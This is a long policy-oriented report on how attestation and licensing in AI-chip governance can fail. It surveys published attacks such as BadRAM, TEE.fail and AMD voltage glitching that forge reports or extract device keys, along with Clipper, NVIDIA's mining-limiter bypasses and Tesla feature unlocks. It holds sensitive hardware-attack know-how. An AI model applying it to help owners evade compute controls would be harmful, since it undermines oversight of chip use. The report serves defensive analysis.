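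The attack exploits a small chip on each memory module that records the module's size. A server's start-up firmware trusts this record. The researchers doubled the recorded size, which gave the processor two addresses for each physical location on the module. SEV-SNP blocked forbidden writes to one address but not the other.

This gave the researchers access to the digest, which AMD's security processor stores in encrypted form in ordinary memory. The encryption hides the digest but doesn't detect when someone puts back an earlier encrypted value. The researchers started a virtual machine containing a backdoor and restored the digest of an approved one. The security processor then signed a report that the approved machine was running. In their demonstration, the victim trusts this report and sends the key that unlocks an encrypted disk, and the backdoor passes the key to the attacker.

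The equipment cost about $10, compared with $170,000 for an earlier attack that spied on memory traffic. The attacker needed administrator control of the server and brief, one-time access to a memory module. Two consumer memory modules had no write protection on the size record, which might allow the attack without any physical access, but those modules did not fit the test servers.

AMD scored BadRAM at 5.3, also medium. Again, the requirements that lower the score are things the owner of a server already has.

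AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* describes a two-part repair. New firmware checks at start-up for pairs of addresses that lead to the same location, and a new field in the attestation report shows whether the check finished without finding any. A remote verifier can tell a repaired server from an unrepaired one only by reading that field. Intel's newer designs already made a similar check. When the researchers put altered memory modules in a server with Intel's TDX, its equivalent of SEV-SNP, the server started but would not create protected virtual machines.

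However, a start-up check tests the memory only once. The BadRAM researchers warned that altered memory hardware could behave normally during the check and misbehave later. They next built Battering RAM, a custom hardware module that cost less than 50 euros and, according to KU Leuven, extracted sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers. AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it would not release a fix because the attack falls outside its published threat model. A cloud customer might accept this if the data centre has good guards, but in a governance regime the guards work for the attacker.

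*FABRICKED* forged the same kind of report on AMD's newest server generation, Zen 5, without physical access, and the forgery succeeded every time. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. They note that disclosure is awkward in confidential computing because the manufacturer must warn cloud companies before it warns their customers, so that the companies can install the fix, even though a cloud company may be the attacker. A chip regulator would have the same difficulty with chip owners, who would need early warning to install a fix but might be the attackers.

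BadRAM does not transfer directly to a GPU like the H100, whose memory is inside the chip package and not on a removable module. It still matters for AI chips, because an owner who can forge the main processor's report can replace the GPU verifier running on that processor with a version that always approves the GPU. A regulator should also ask where the GPU stores its own measurements between start-up and signing, and what protects them.

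### A verifier that checks too little

A verifier that skips a step can approve a chip it should reject. If it skipped the revocation check, it would accept a key that NVIDIA knows has leaked. If it didn't compare the measurements with the approved values, it would confirm that the chip is genuine but accept any firmware. A bug in how the verifier reads certificates or messages can have the same effect as skipping a step.

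The Clipper chip shows how much damage one weak check can do to a policy. The US government proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls and data strongly while still allowing police with legal authority to listen in. Before two chips could communicate, the sender had to transmit a 128-bit *Law Enforcement Access Field*. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field.

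The field had three parts: 32 bits for the sending chip's serial number, 80 bits for an encrypted copy of the conversation key, and a 16-bit checksum. Two federal agencies each held half of the key that could decrypt the copy, so investigators needed both halves. The receiving chip did not have that key, so it could not tell whether the 80 bits contained the right conversation key and relied entirely on the checksum.

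Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that this was not enough. A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. For any one conversation, 2¹¹² of the 2¹²⁸ possible fields would have a correct checksum, so the chance that a random field would pass was:

2¹¹² ÷ 2¹²⁸ = 1 ÷ 2¹⁶ = 1 in 65,536

A cheater would need about 65,536 guesses on average, and could test them on their own chip without contacting anyone. Blaze used a prototype computer card with a related chip, which took about 38 milliseconds per operation. At that speed, 65,536 guesses take about 42 minutes. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average to about five years on one card, and a 64-bit checksum to about 22 billion years.

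Few callers would wait 42 minutes for a call to connect, but the delay would hardly matter for an encrypted file or email. The government kept the cipher and the checksum method secret, and the hardware resisted tampering, but these protections did not stop Blaze because he used only the card's normal interface.

A forged field passed the receiving chip's check but contained only random bits where investigators expected the key. Blaze also described simpler tricks that worked only if both parties cheated. Forgery was more serious because it let a cheat communicate with users who had not modified their devices. A cheat could now use the strong encryption the government had offered without giving it the access it wanted in return.

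The US standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and that private use was voluntary. Police could still listen to users who followed the rules, but the criminals the policy was meant to catch had the most reason to forge the field. AI chip governance has the same problem, because a regulator learns little about smugglers from a check they can fake.

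The flaw was one of several reasons Clipper failed. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that critics also asked why criminals would choose a system that the government had announced it could decrypt, who would protect the database of keys, and why industry should buy special hardware when software encryption was becoming practical. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip, and the government had abandoned Clipper by 1998.

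### A genuine report from another machine

Clipper had another weakness that a longer checksum would not have fixed. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes a user, Alice, who sends Carol a valid access field that belongs to Bob. Carol's phone accepts it, and police who decrypt the field find Bob's identity. Schneier adds that besides letting people frame the innocent, this would let a guilty Bob claim in court that he had been framed. A regulator who wanted to penalise a chip owner based on attestation reports could face the same defence.

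Modern attestation has a similar gap. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reports of confidential virtual machines certify what code is running but not where. Suppose an owner has one server with an approved GPU and another with a GPU running altered firmware. A regulator sends a random challenge to the second server, which forwards it to the approved GPU and returns that GPU's reply. The reply contains the correct challenge and genuine certificates, signature and measurements, but it describes the wrong GPU. The challenge does not prevent this, because the approved GPU signs it when it arrives.

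A report borrowed from another chip fails if the regulator keeps a register of chips and requests a report from each listed chip, because the other chip cannot sign with the missing chip's device key. An owner who must account for 1,000 chips needs 1,000 different keys. Borrowing is much more useful when the regulator asks about a server or a training run, because the owner could run the work on altered or unregistered GPUs and present reports from approved ones. TEE.fail, an attack published by Georgia Tech and others in 2025, included a borrowed GPU report of this kind.

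The remedy is to bind the GPU's report to the machine and session that use it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that binds it to the machine by placing the GPU's report inside the main processor's. Software in a confidential virtual machine collects the report from the attached GPUs, adds details of the server, and puts both in a field that Intel's processor includes in its own signed report. A verifier can then see which GPU report that virtual machine presented. Swapping in another GPU report afterwards would invalidate the processor's signature.

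Binding to the session means ensuring that the verifier is connected to the machine it has just checked. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) examines how, without this binding, a client may receive a valid certificate from one computer and a valid attestation report from another. An attacker who controls the first computer can read the client's data and pass it on to the genuine service, so the client gets the expected answer and notices nothing. To prevent this, the report must cover the endpoint of the encrypted connection that receives the data.

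Current products supply many of the parts. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checks a report from Intel's processor together with one from the GPU. The link between the two chips is encrypted, and the GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after its attestation succeeds. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing confidential workloads across many servers, also puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for each server. But checking two genuine reports does not prove that they come from the same server. In the Intel-based system that nests one report in the other, that proof comes from software its builders added on top of the vendors' attestation. A regulator would therefore have to examine each deployment's software as well as its chips.

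Nesting also makes the GPU's evidence depend on the main processor. An owner who can forge the processor's report, as BadRAM and *FABRICKED* did on AMD servers, can put any genuine GPU report inside it. Rezabek and colleagues tie a virtual machine's report to a separate security chip in the same chassis to try to show that the machine is in a trusted data centre, where nobody would carry out physical attacks. This suits a customer who trusts a large cloud company, but it would suit a regulator only if someone other than the owner controlled access to the building.

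A regime could avoid some of this dependence if the chip that does the work also signed the record of it. The separate supervising processor that Petrie and Aarne propose would lack that advantage and would need its own binding to the AI chip.

Binding matters for messages to a chip as well as for reports from it. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes another Caliptra flaw from August 2026, which affects the signed tokens engineers use to unlock a chip's debugging functions. Caliptra did not properly check which device a token was for, so a valid token for one chip could unlock another. The flaw's severity score was only 1.8, because the attacker needs access to the integrator's service for signing tokens. But an owner who obtained one token for a legitimate repair might still be able to use it on other chips.

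## What follows when a chip's secret key is extracted?

An owner who has copied a device key can sign reports on a laptop, whereas one who borrows a report from another machine still needs a genuine chip to sign each new challenge. With the key, the owner can write any report, include the verifier's challenge and produce a valid signature. The report can describe firmware that never ran or a server that doesn't exist, and the owner can send it from anywhere.

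Someone who extracts the key once needs no further access to the chip. They can keep the key for years, copy it to many computers or sell it. Even if the manufacturer later fixes the flaw that exposed the key, the stolen copy still works until verifiers stop accepting it.

A device key identifies only one chip, so a stolen key is of limited use against a regulator who keeps a register of chips. But some verifiers accept any genuine chip. Several blockchain networks, for example, let a computer join from anywhere if it presents an acceptable report. With such verifiers, an attacker could use one stolen key to pass off many unprotected computers as protected ones.

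Researchers have extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server CPUs, but nobody appears to have published an extraction from an AI chip. The CPU results still matter for AI chips because NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the CPU, and because AI chips, like CPUs, depend on boot ROMs, fuses and small security processors.

### Keys read from memory traffic

Intel's server processors have a Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed that someone who possesses a server could extract this key by monitoring the traffic between the processor and its memory. They named the attack TEE.fail, after *trusted execution environment*, the general term for protected areas such as confidential virtual machines.

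The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and physical access to its memory modules. Earlier work had put the cost of the spying equipment at about $170,000. The TEE.fail team built its own for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. This equipment could monitor only one of the server's memory channels, but that was enough for the attack. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

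Intel encrypts the memory of these protected areas deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An eavesdropper can't read the values but can recognise one that recurs. A program that signs a report looks up entries in a table, and a secret number determines which ones. By matching encrypted values, the researchers worked out which entries the program had looked up and calculated the key from them. They needed to observe only one signature.

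Intel's earlier protection for consumer processors used non-deterministic encryption but covered at most 512 MB of memory. Intel accepted weaker, deterministic encryption to protect up to 1 TB on servers.

Intel's verification system gave its highest rating to the fully updated servers in the experiment. It gave the same rating to a report that the researchers forged with a stolen key and filled with nonsensical measurements. Intel's notice about the Georgia Tech attack covers the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how these chips encrypt memory. It considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope, as does AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

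The researchers also attacked AMD's newest server generation, Zen 5, but they extracted keys belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine, not the key that identifies the chip. A likely reason is that AMD signs attestation reports on a separate security processor with its own internal memory, so the chip's key need not cross the wires the equipment can monitor. On Intel's chips, the code that uses the certification key runs on the main processor and keeps its data in ordinary memory modules. A regulator assessing how exposed a device key is should therefore ask where the chip uses the key as well as where it stores it.

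### Keys taken from the security processor

A separate security processor has its own weaknesses. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked AMD's by very briefly lowering its supply voltage during start-up. A well-timed dip can make a processor skip a step or miscalculate. Here it made the boot ROM accept the researchers' public key in place of AMD's, so the security processor ran firmware they had signed.

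The equipment cost about $42: $30 for a small microcontroller and $12 for a device that rewrites flash memory. The attacker also has to open the server and solder wires to its motherboard. Fewer than 1 in 500 attempts succeeded even after tuning, but each attempt took about three seconds and needed no supervision. The average time to succeed ranged from 13.5 minutes on the oldest chip to 46.5 minutes on the newest. Preparing the newest chip took the researchers under four hours.

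The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, every AMD server generation that supported encrypted virtual machines at the time. It yielded the secrets from which each chip derives its signing keys. As proof, the researchers used the stolen keys to sign the title of their own paper, and anyone can check those signatures against public keys from AMD's servers. A genuine chip would never sign that text, so the signatures also show that someone who holds a chip's key can sign whatever they choose with it.

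The worst consequence for a cloud customer is that the attacker doesn't have to enter the data centre. They can buy one AMD processor, extract its key at home and use forged reports to trick a customer into trusting a malicious machine. Buhren and Krachenfels reported these findings to AMD, which acknowledged them but gave no official statement.

### Keys tied to firmware versions

Zen 1 and Zen 2 chips sign their reports with one permanent key. If a firmware flaw exposes that key, updating the firmware doesn't help, because the chip still has the same key and AMD has no way to revoke it. An owner could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and then sign reports that falsely list the latest firmware version.

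AMD tried to solve this in Zen 3 (sold for servers as EPYC Milan) by tying the signing key to the firmware's security version. Each chip has a secret *seed* in its fuses. At start-up, the boot ROM runs the seed through a hash function, which is practically impossible to reverse. The lower the firmware's version, the more times the boot ROM hashes the seed. It blocks access to the seed until the next power-on and passes only the results to the firmware, which derives the signing key from them.

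Suppose that the highest possible version is 5 and the seed is *s*. Write H(*s*) for the result of hashing *s* once. The secret for version *v* is then *s* hashed 5 − *v* times:

| Firmware version | Secret for that version | Other versions whose secrets a thief could compute from it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | *s* | 4, 3, 2 and 1 |
| 4 | H(*s*) | 3, 2 and 1 |
| 3 | H(H(*s*)) | 2 and 1 |
| 2 | H(H(H(*s*))) | 1 |
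| 1 | H(H(H(H(*s*)))) | None |

Suppose version 3 has a flaw that lets an owner steal its secret, H(H(*s*)). The owner can hash this again to get the secrets for versions 2 and 1. To get the secret for version 4, they would have to work backwards from H(H(*s*)) to H(*s*), which the hash function prevents. Once AMD fixes the flaw in version 4 and verifiers refuse anything older, the stolen secret is useless, and the owner can pass verification only by installing version 4.

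AMD's real scheme goes up to version 255, so a chip with version 4 firmware hashes its seed 251 times. The chip repeats this for several pieces of firmware, each with its own version number. AMD lets newer firmware compute the keys of older versions so that an updated server can still work with a customer whose software expects older firmware.

The scheme is meant to let a verifier tell updated chips from outdated ones even when the owner lies, but it works only if the owner doesn't have the seed *s*. An owner who has *s* can hash it once to get the version 4 secret, or use it unchanged as the version 5 secret. Releasing another version doesn't help, because the chip will derive that version's key from the same seed. A report the owner signs on a laptop is as valid as one from an updated chip, so the verifier can no longer rely on the version number.

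Buhren and Krachenfels obtained the seed of their Zen 3 chip in this way. The boot ROM reads the firmware's version number from a label, and the signature check is supposed to ensure that the label is accurate. Once the voltage fault had made the chip accept their signature, they could label their own firmware with the highest version. In the example above, firmware labelled version 5 receives *s* itself. From the real seed, the researchers derived valid keys for every possible combination of firmware versions. They concluded that users must consider attestation broken on all three generations.

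TEE.fail gets around version checks differently, by extracting the key from an Intel server that is up to date. The attacker therefore doesn't need to fake a newer firmware version.

### A seed extracted by software alone

Voltage faults require someone to open each server and solder wires to it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the seed from an EPYC Milan processor without doing either. Their attack needs full control of the server's software and the ability to rewrite the flash memory that holds its firmware, both of which any owner has. They rewrote the flash through the server's remote-management controller.

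The attack combines two flaws. One, a *loader flaw*, lets the attacker run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD signs Milan's encrypted firmware file, not the code the chip decrypts from it, so an attacker who controls the decryption can change the code without invalidating the signature. This requires a secret that is identical in every Milan processor, so someone has to obtain it only once. The remaining computation takes a few minutes on average.

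A *fuse flaw* then exposes the seed. AMD prevents the firmware from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin found two ways to learn the seed by writing. One permanently makes the chip trust the attacker's public key instead of AMD's. The other requires a restart for each of the seed's 256 bits and overwrites the seed in the process, so the attacker can then sign valid reports as that chip, but the chip itself no longer can. AMD had designed an error check for these fuses that would have obstructed the second method, but it was not switched on.

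Both methods permanently change the fuses. An inspector with the chip and the right equipment might find these changes, but a remote verifier would see only valid reports.

AMD has fixed only part of this problem. It disclosed the loader flaw in 2021 and released MilanPI 1.0.0.3, which no longer used encrypted firmware and had a higher security version. But the underlying mistake is in the boot ROM, which nobody can change, and Milan has no rollback protection for the firmware that the boot ROM loads, so an owner can reinstall the old release and use the loader flaw again. The update did limit what the owner gains, because the old release receives only an old version's key. Shen and Qin consider this an effective defence against the loader flaw on its own.

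The fuse flaw removes that defence, and AMD has not announced a fix. Shen and Qin reported the flaw on April 8, 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack first has to exploit another flaw that AMD had already disclosed. On May 12, AMD published *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), which describes the loader attack as mitigated since 2021 and impossible on modern firmware but does not mention the fuses.

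That description is accurate for a server that keeps its modern firmware, but an owner who wants to cheat can install the old release in private, extract the seed, and from then on sign reports that list the newest release as installed. Shen and Qin have also published the code for the whole attack, so repeating it takes much less skill than discovering it did.

AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check a digest of the decrypted firmware, which fixes the loader flaw. Shen and Qin demonstrated the fuse flaw only on Milan, so it is unclear whether later chips share it. On Milan, a verifier can't tell from a report whether the chip's seed has been extracted, so a cautious verifier would have to reject every Milan processor, including those of honest owners.

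In *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead cite the extraction as evidence that the manufacturer's own security core can fail in practice. They still think that relying on AMD alone exposes a customer to much less risk than relying on everyone who runs a cloud. That comparison offers a regulator little reassurance, because a regulator can't rely on the operator instead if the chip's security core fails.

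A seed could also leak without any attack on the chip. The Ritual engineer argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they ship, and that a government could compel them to hand these over. The engineer calls this speculative, but AMD's version-bound keys make it plausible, because AMD's key server issues a certificate for a given chip at a given firmware version on request, and keeping the seeds would be the simplest way to do that. A state relying on attestation under a treaty would want to know whether the manufacturer kept copies, because a copy from a company database works as well as one taken from the chip.

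### What the CPU results mean for GPUs

These attacks all target CPUs, and none of them extracts a GPU's device key. They affect GPUs because NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines. *C8s* calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" in this arrangement. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the confidential virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the GPU and has full power to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises it also undermines the GPU's protection.

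TEE.fail demonstrates this with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in Intel's confidential virtual machines. The attack uses a stolen key to forge the Intel report and presents a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from the attacker's machine. Two applications, a service for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation this way while running with no hardware protection. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack breaks GPU attestation because GPU attestation relies on confidential virtual machines as its trust anchor.

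Putting the GPU's report inside the CPU's, as *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* does, offers no protection against this, because an owner with the stolen key can write the outer report too. Intel's verification service sends the GPU's part of the evidence to NVIDIA to check, but NVIDIA would find a genuine signature.

A stolen CPU key does not let an owner fake GPUs that don't exist, so a register of GPUs still works if the regulator checks the signatures on its own computers. The key endangers the guarantees that depend on the CPU to attest to something, such as which GPU did a piece of work, what software controlled it, or whether a verifier on the same server ran without tampering. Workload records are therefore more exposed than a count of GPUs or a report on one GPU's firmware.

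As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extraction of the device key from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Gu and colleagues' list of published research on NVIDIA GPUs includes spying on electromagnetic emissions, leaks through shared caches and code injection, but no extraction of the device key. A regulator should not assume the same of NVIDIA's smaller embedded chips or other companies' accelerators.

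The absence of a published attack is only weak evidence that the key is safe. NVIDIA's secrecy makes the chips harder to study, and a smuggler or intelligence agency that extracted a key would have good reason to keep that secret. The TEE.fail attack on CPUs would be hard to adapt to an H100, because the memory wiring is inside the chip package, where it is difficult to attach equipment.

Voltage faults are more worrying because they work from outside the package and don't depend on a coding mistake. NVIDIA has patented a circuit in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor one another's voltage and raise an alarm. Buhren and Krachenfels call the idea promising, but warn that some voltage dips might cause faults without setting off the alarm. They add that electromagnetic pulses can cause similar faults without touching the power supply. A patent doesn't show that any particular GPU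 contains the circuit, so a regulator would have to ask NVIDIA or pay a laboratory to test the chips. The laboratory should also test whether firmware can write to the fuses that hold the device key, since AMD protected its seed only against reading.

If someone extracted a GPU's root secrets, tying keys to firmware would not contain the damage. An attacker who had Hopper's fused secret and knew how keys are derived from it could combine it with the measurements of approved firmware to calculate the attestation key the chip would have when running that firmware. The attacker could then sign a clean attestation report for the GPU, whatever its actual state.

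### Location checks after a key leaks

Once a decoy in Singapore holds the key, the real chip in Shenzhen never has to connect to the internet again. Faster networks, stricter time limits and additional servers don't expose the decoy, because it really is where the owner claims the chip is.

It therefore matters which key signs the reply. If the GPU signs with its own device key, no published attack lets a decoy reply in its place. If the server instead trusts a program on the host computer because an Intel CPU attests to it, an owner with under $1,000 of equipment can forge the evidence. The second arrangement is attractive because it needs only new software, whereas timing a signature inside the GPU needs NVIDIA's cooperation.

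TEE.fail reports that several blockchain projects responded to the attack by adding checks that a machine is in a secure data centre. Such a check helps only if it doesn't rely on the leaked key. The Ritual engineer notes that Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and that anyone could run it on an Intel server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google. The report shows that the processor and firmware are genuine, but Google signs nothing in it that gives the processor's location.

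The separate security chip that Rezabek and colleagues use would help here, because the cloud company certifies it and a thief with only the Intel key could not produce the chip's signature. Intel has proposed a simpler method, in which a processor's operator signs a statement that the processor is in their custody. Both methods rely on the operator's honesty, so neither would constrain an operator who was smuggling chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* identifies a GPU by small peculiarities in its timing, without using manufacturers' keys.

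If the regulator lists every chip, a smuggler has to extract a separate key for each one they move, and the work this takes becomes the main remaining obstacle. As a rough guide, automated attempts on AMD's Zen 3 processors take an average of 46.5 minutes per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take 7,750 hours, or about 32 days on ten workbenches running around the clock. If each chip also took four hours to prepare, that would add 40,000 hours of skilled work, or about 20 person-years. A state could do this, and a large smuggling business probably could too. Practice would reduce the preparation time, while broken chips would add to the cost. A software attack like the one on Milan would remove most of the manual work, since the owner could run it on thousands of servers without opening any of them.

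## How do usage limits and licences fail?

An owner with a copied device key can lie about a chip but still needs a licence to run it. To run it without one, the owner has to defeat the check that accepts licences, the meter that counts them down or the mechanism that halts the chip. No AI chip on the market enforces usage licences, so the evidence comes from published designs and from limits on graphics cards and cars that miners and researchers overcame.

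### A licence from start to finish

The most detailed scheme for existing chips is the one that Petrie (2024) set out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Researchers call the approach *offline licensing*, because a chip can check a licence without a network connection. It has four steps:

1. The chip starts by secure boot. Its firmware contains the licensing code and the regulator's public key.
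2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory. It checks the device ID, the licence number, the size of the allowance and the regulator's signature. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. The firmware records the licence number, so that the same licence won't work again, and adds the allowance to the meter.
4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

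Petrie's example licence of 10¹⁵ clock cycles lasts about 6.4 days on a chip that runs at 1.8 GHz (1.8 billion cycles per second).

He counts clock cycles because they roughly measure time in use, and he wants to switch chips on or off, not control what they compute. If the chip loses power after two days, the owner loses the remaining 4.4 days of the licence. Saving the unused time would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't.

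Petrie estimates that a prototype would take three months and a more robust implementation six, and that a firmware update could bring the scheme to chips already sold. He accepts that the scheme would be open to physical attack, but thinks such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rates the firmware version as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance.

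### Ways around the licence

An owner could evade a usage limit by installing an older firmware release that has no licensing code. Secure boot would accept it because the manufacturer's signature is still valid. Petrie proposes countering this with rollback protection and a signed report that the owner has raised the minimum firmware version.

Rollback protection doesn't help if the manufacturer's signing key leaks, or if an employee hides a backdoor in a new release. Whoever can sign firmware can remove the licence check, or replace the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware, and issue their own licences. The manufacturer's key is therefore at least as sensitive as the regulator's. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, or perhaps two thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key is not enough to issue a licence. For the manufacturer's key, he recommends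 only that the company keep it secure.

**Reused licences.** The chip has to remember which licences it has used. If it keeps the list in ordinary flash memory, the owner can erase the list. Signing the list doesn't prevent reuse, because the owner can save an early signed copy and restore it later.

Petrie's preferred remedy is to record used licences in fuses, which nobody can reset, but he guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. A chip that ran continuously for five years would use about 284 licences of 6.4 days each. If each licence took one bit and the chip had 100 to spare, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, and every restart would waste a fuse bit and the rest of a licence.

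A chip without secure memory could instead generate a random number at each start and ask the regulator to sign it. Old signatures would then be useless, but the chip would need a new one from the regulator every time it started.

**One licence for many chips.** If an owner can change a chip's device ID, a single licence can unlock thousands of chips. To prevent this, Petrie proposes giving each chip a unique ID that is very hard to modify. The ID needn't be secret, and the owner must be able to read it to apply for a licence.

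Caliptra's debug-unlock flaw, CVE-2026-11836, is a real case of an approval that wasn't tied to one device. According to OSV's entry, it affects only devices that share the same unlocking authority. Each device still issues a 384-bit random challenge, so old tokens can't be reused. An attacker therefore needs continued access to the integrator's signing service to get a fresh token for every unlock.

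This makes the flaw much less useful to a smuggler than a reusable licence would be. The number of devices it affects depends on how many the integrator lets share an authority. The flaw could still matter to a licensing scheme, because debugging functions often let an engineer read or change a chip's internal state. If those functions can access the meter, someone with permission to debug one chip could run another without limit.

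An owner might tamper with the wires that carry the usage meter's signals. If the meter misses half the cycles, a 6.4-day licence lasts nearly 13 days. Petrie thinks this is hard to prevent in general. He suggests taking several readings, for instance from different hardware clocks, and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree. An honest owner with a faulty clock would also lose the rest of their licence.

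Even an accurate meter is useless if the chip rarely checks it against the allowance. Petrie would tie this check to an operation that the chip performs constantly and the owner can't easily disable. He says least about protecting the mechanism that halts the chip, which depends on how the manufacturer builds it.

An unlicensed chip need not stop completely. Ansari describes a version, from the research organisation RAND, in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones. Slowing an honest owner's chips by mistake would still do great harm, but it might leave the owner enough capacity to save work and find the fault.

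**Stockpiled licences.** Petrie's countermeasure to stockpiling is a signed report that the chip has used its earlier licences. An owner with a copied device key could forge this report, as they could the one about the minimum firmware version.

### NVIDIA's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

In February 2021 NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned Ethereum by running repetitive calculations on their cards, and they were buying so many that gamers struggled to find any. A company spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021), said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

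NVIDIA itself undid the limiter within a month. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that driver 470.05, a release for developers and Windows testers, lacked part of the limiter's code. Cards accepted the driver because it had a genuine NVIDIA signature, and some could then mine at full speed. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, which had no expiry mechanism.

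The damage was limited because the driver ran on Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux. Other checks also kept working, including one that looked for the narrow data connections typical of mining machines. Smith estimated that a card without the limit could earn about $5 a day.

NVIDIA closed the loophole only in cards shipped from mid-May 2021 onward, which needed driver 466.27 or later, as Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. He thought it most likely that NVIDIA had set a fuse or two in the new chips to make them reject older firmware, and that the newer firmware would then reject older drivers. NVIDIA didn't label the revised cards differently, so nobody could tell from the box which kind it held.

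Miners also found ways past the limiter without NVIDIA's help. The mining program NBMiner recovered up to 70% of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*. A rival, NiceHash, announced the same figure in August 2021. Some miners mined Ethereum alongside a second currency to use the card's full capacity.

On May 8, 2022, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reported that NiceHash had completely unlocked every limited model except two. An outside party had verified the unlock. NiceHash didn't reveal its method, presumably to make a repair harder, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. The two remaining models had a newer version of the limiter, and NiceHash then recovered 90% of their speed (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces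 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, 2022). Developers took months to find these bypasses, but a card's owner only had to download software to use one.

The limiter lost its purpose when Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022, and about a month later NVIDIA released a driver without it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports a test in which the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's mining rate from 75 million to more than 103 million calculations per second.

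The limiter had a harder task than a usage licence, because it had to recognise one kind of work and leave everything else alone. Petrie expects a licence to be simpler to build because it doesn't have to tell workloads apart. The tricks that miners used to hide or dilute their work wouldn't work against a meter that counts every cycle. The limiter also relied partly on a driver that runs on the owner's computer, whereas Petrie's design puts the whole check in firmware inside the chip.

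The March 2021 driver is a closer parallel. The company that signs the software signed a release without the limit, so nobody had to break any cryptography. An AI chip manufacturer could make the same mistake if it keeps internal versions of its firmware without licensing code, which it may need for testing. It could then protect the chips still in the factory, but it would depend on owners to install the repair on chips already sold.

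### Tesla's paid features

Tesla builds some features into its cars and leaves them switched off until the owner pays. Prices in 2023 ranged from $300 for heated rear seats and a heated steering wheel to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unpatchable AMD Chip Flaw Unlocks Paid Tesla Feature Upgrades*.

Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, attacked the AMD security processor in an electric car's entertainment computer. They used the same kind of voltage fault that Buhren and Krachenfels had used on AMD's servers. This gave them full control of the computer, and they used it to switch on the rear seat heaters without paying.

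No software update from AMD or Tesla can remove the underlying weakness. The owner has to repeat the attack each time the entertainment computer starts, but the computer seldom restarts, and the altered settings survive an ordinary restart.

Tesla was still able to protect the feature with a separate processor, the gateway, which stores the list of what each car may do. Tesla told the researchers that from software release 2022.44, the gateway would change the seat-heater setting only if it received a valid signature. The car in the demonstration had older gateway software. On an updated car, an owner would have to break the gateway as well. One of the researchers also told Tom's Hardware that not every paid upgrade could be unlocked.

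This remedy worked because the gateway was outside the part that the researchers had broken. If a licence check runs entirely on the compromised processor, an owner who controls that processor can skip the check, even if the licence's signature is impossible to forge. Tesla was also helped by the fact that most drivers want their car's updates, an advantage that a chip regulator may lack.

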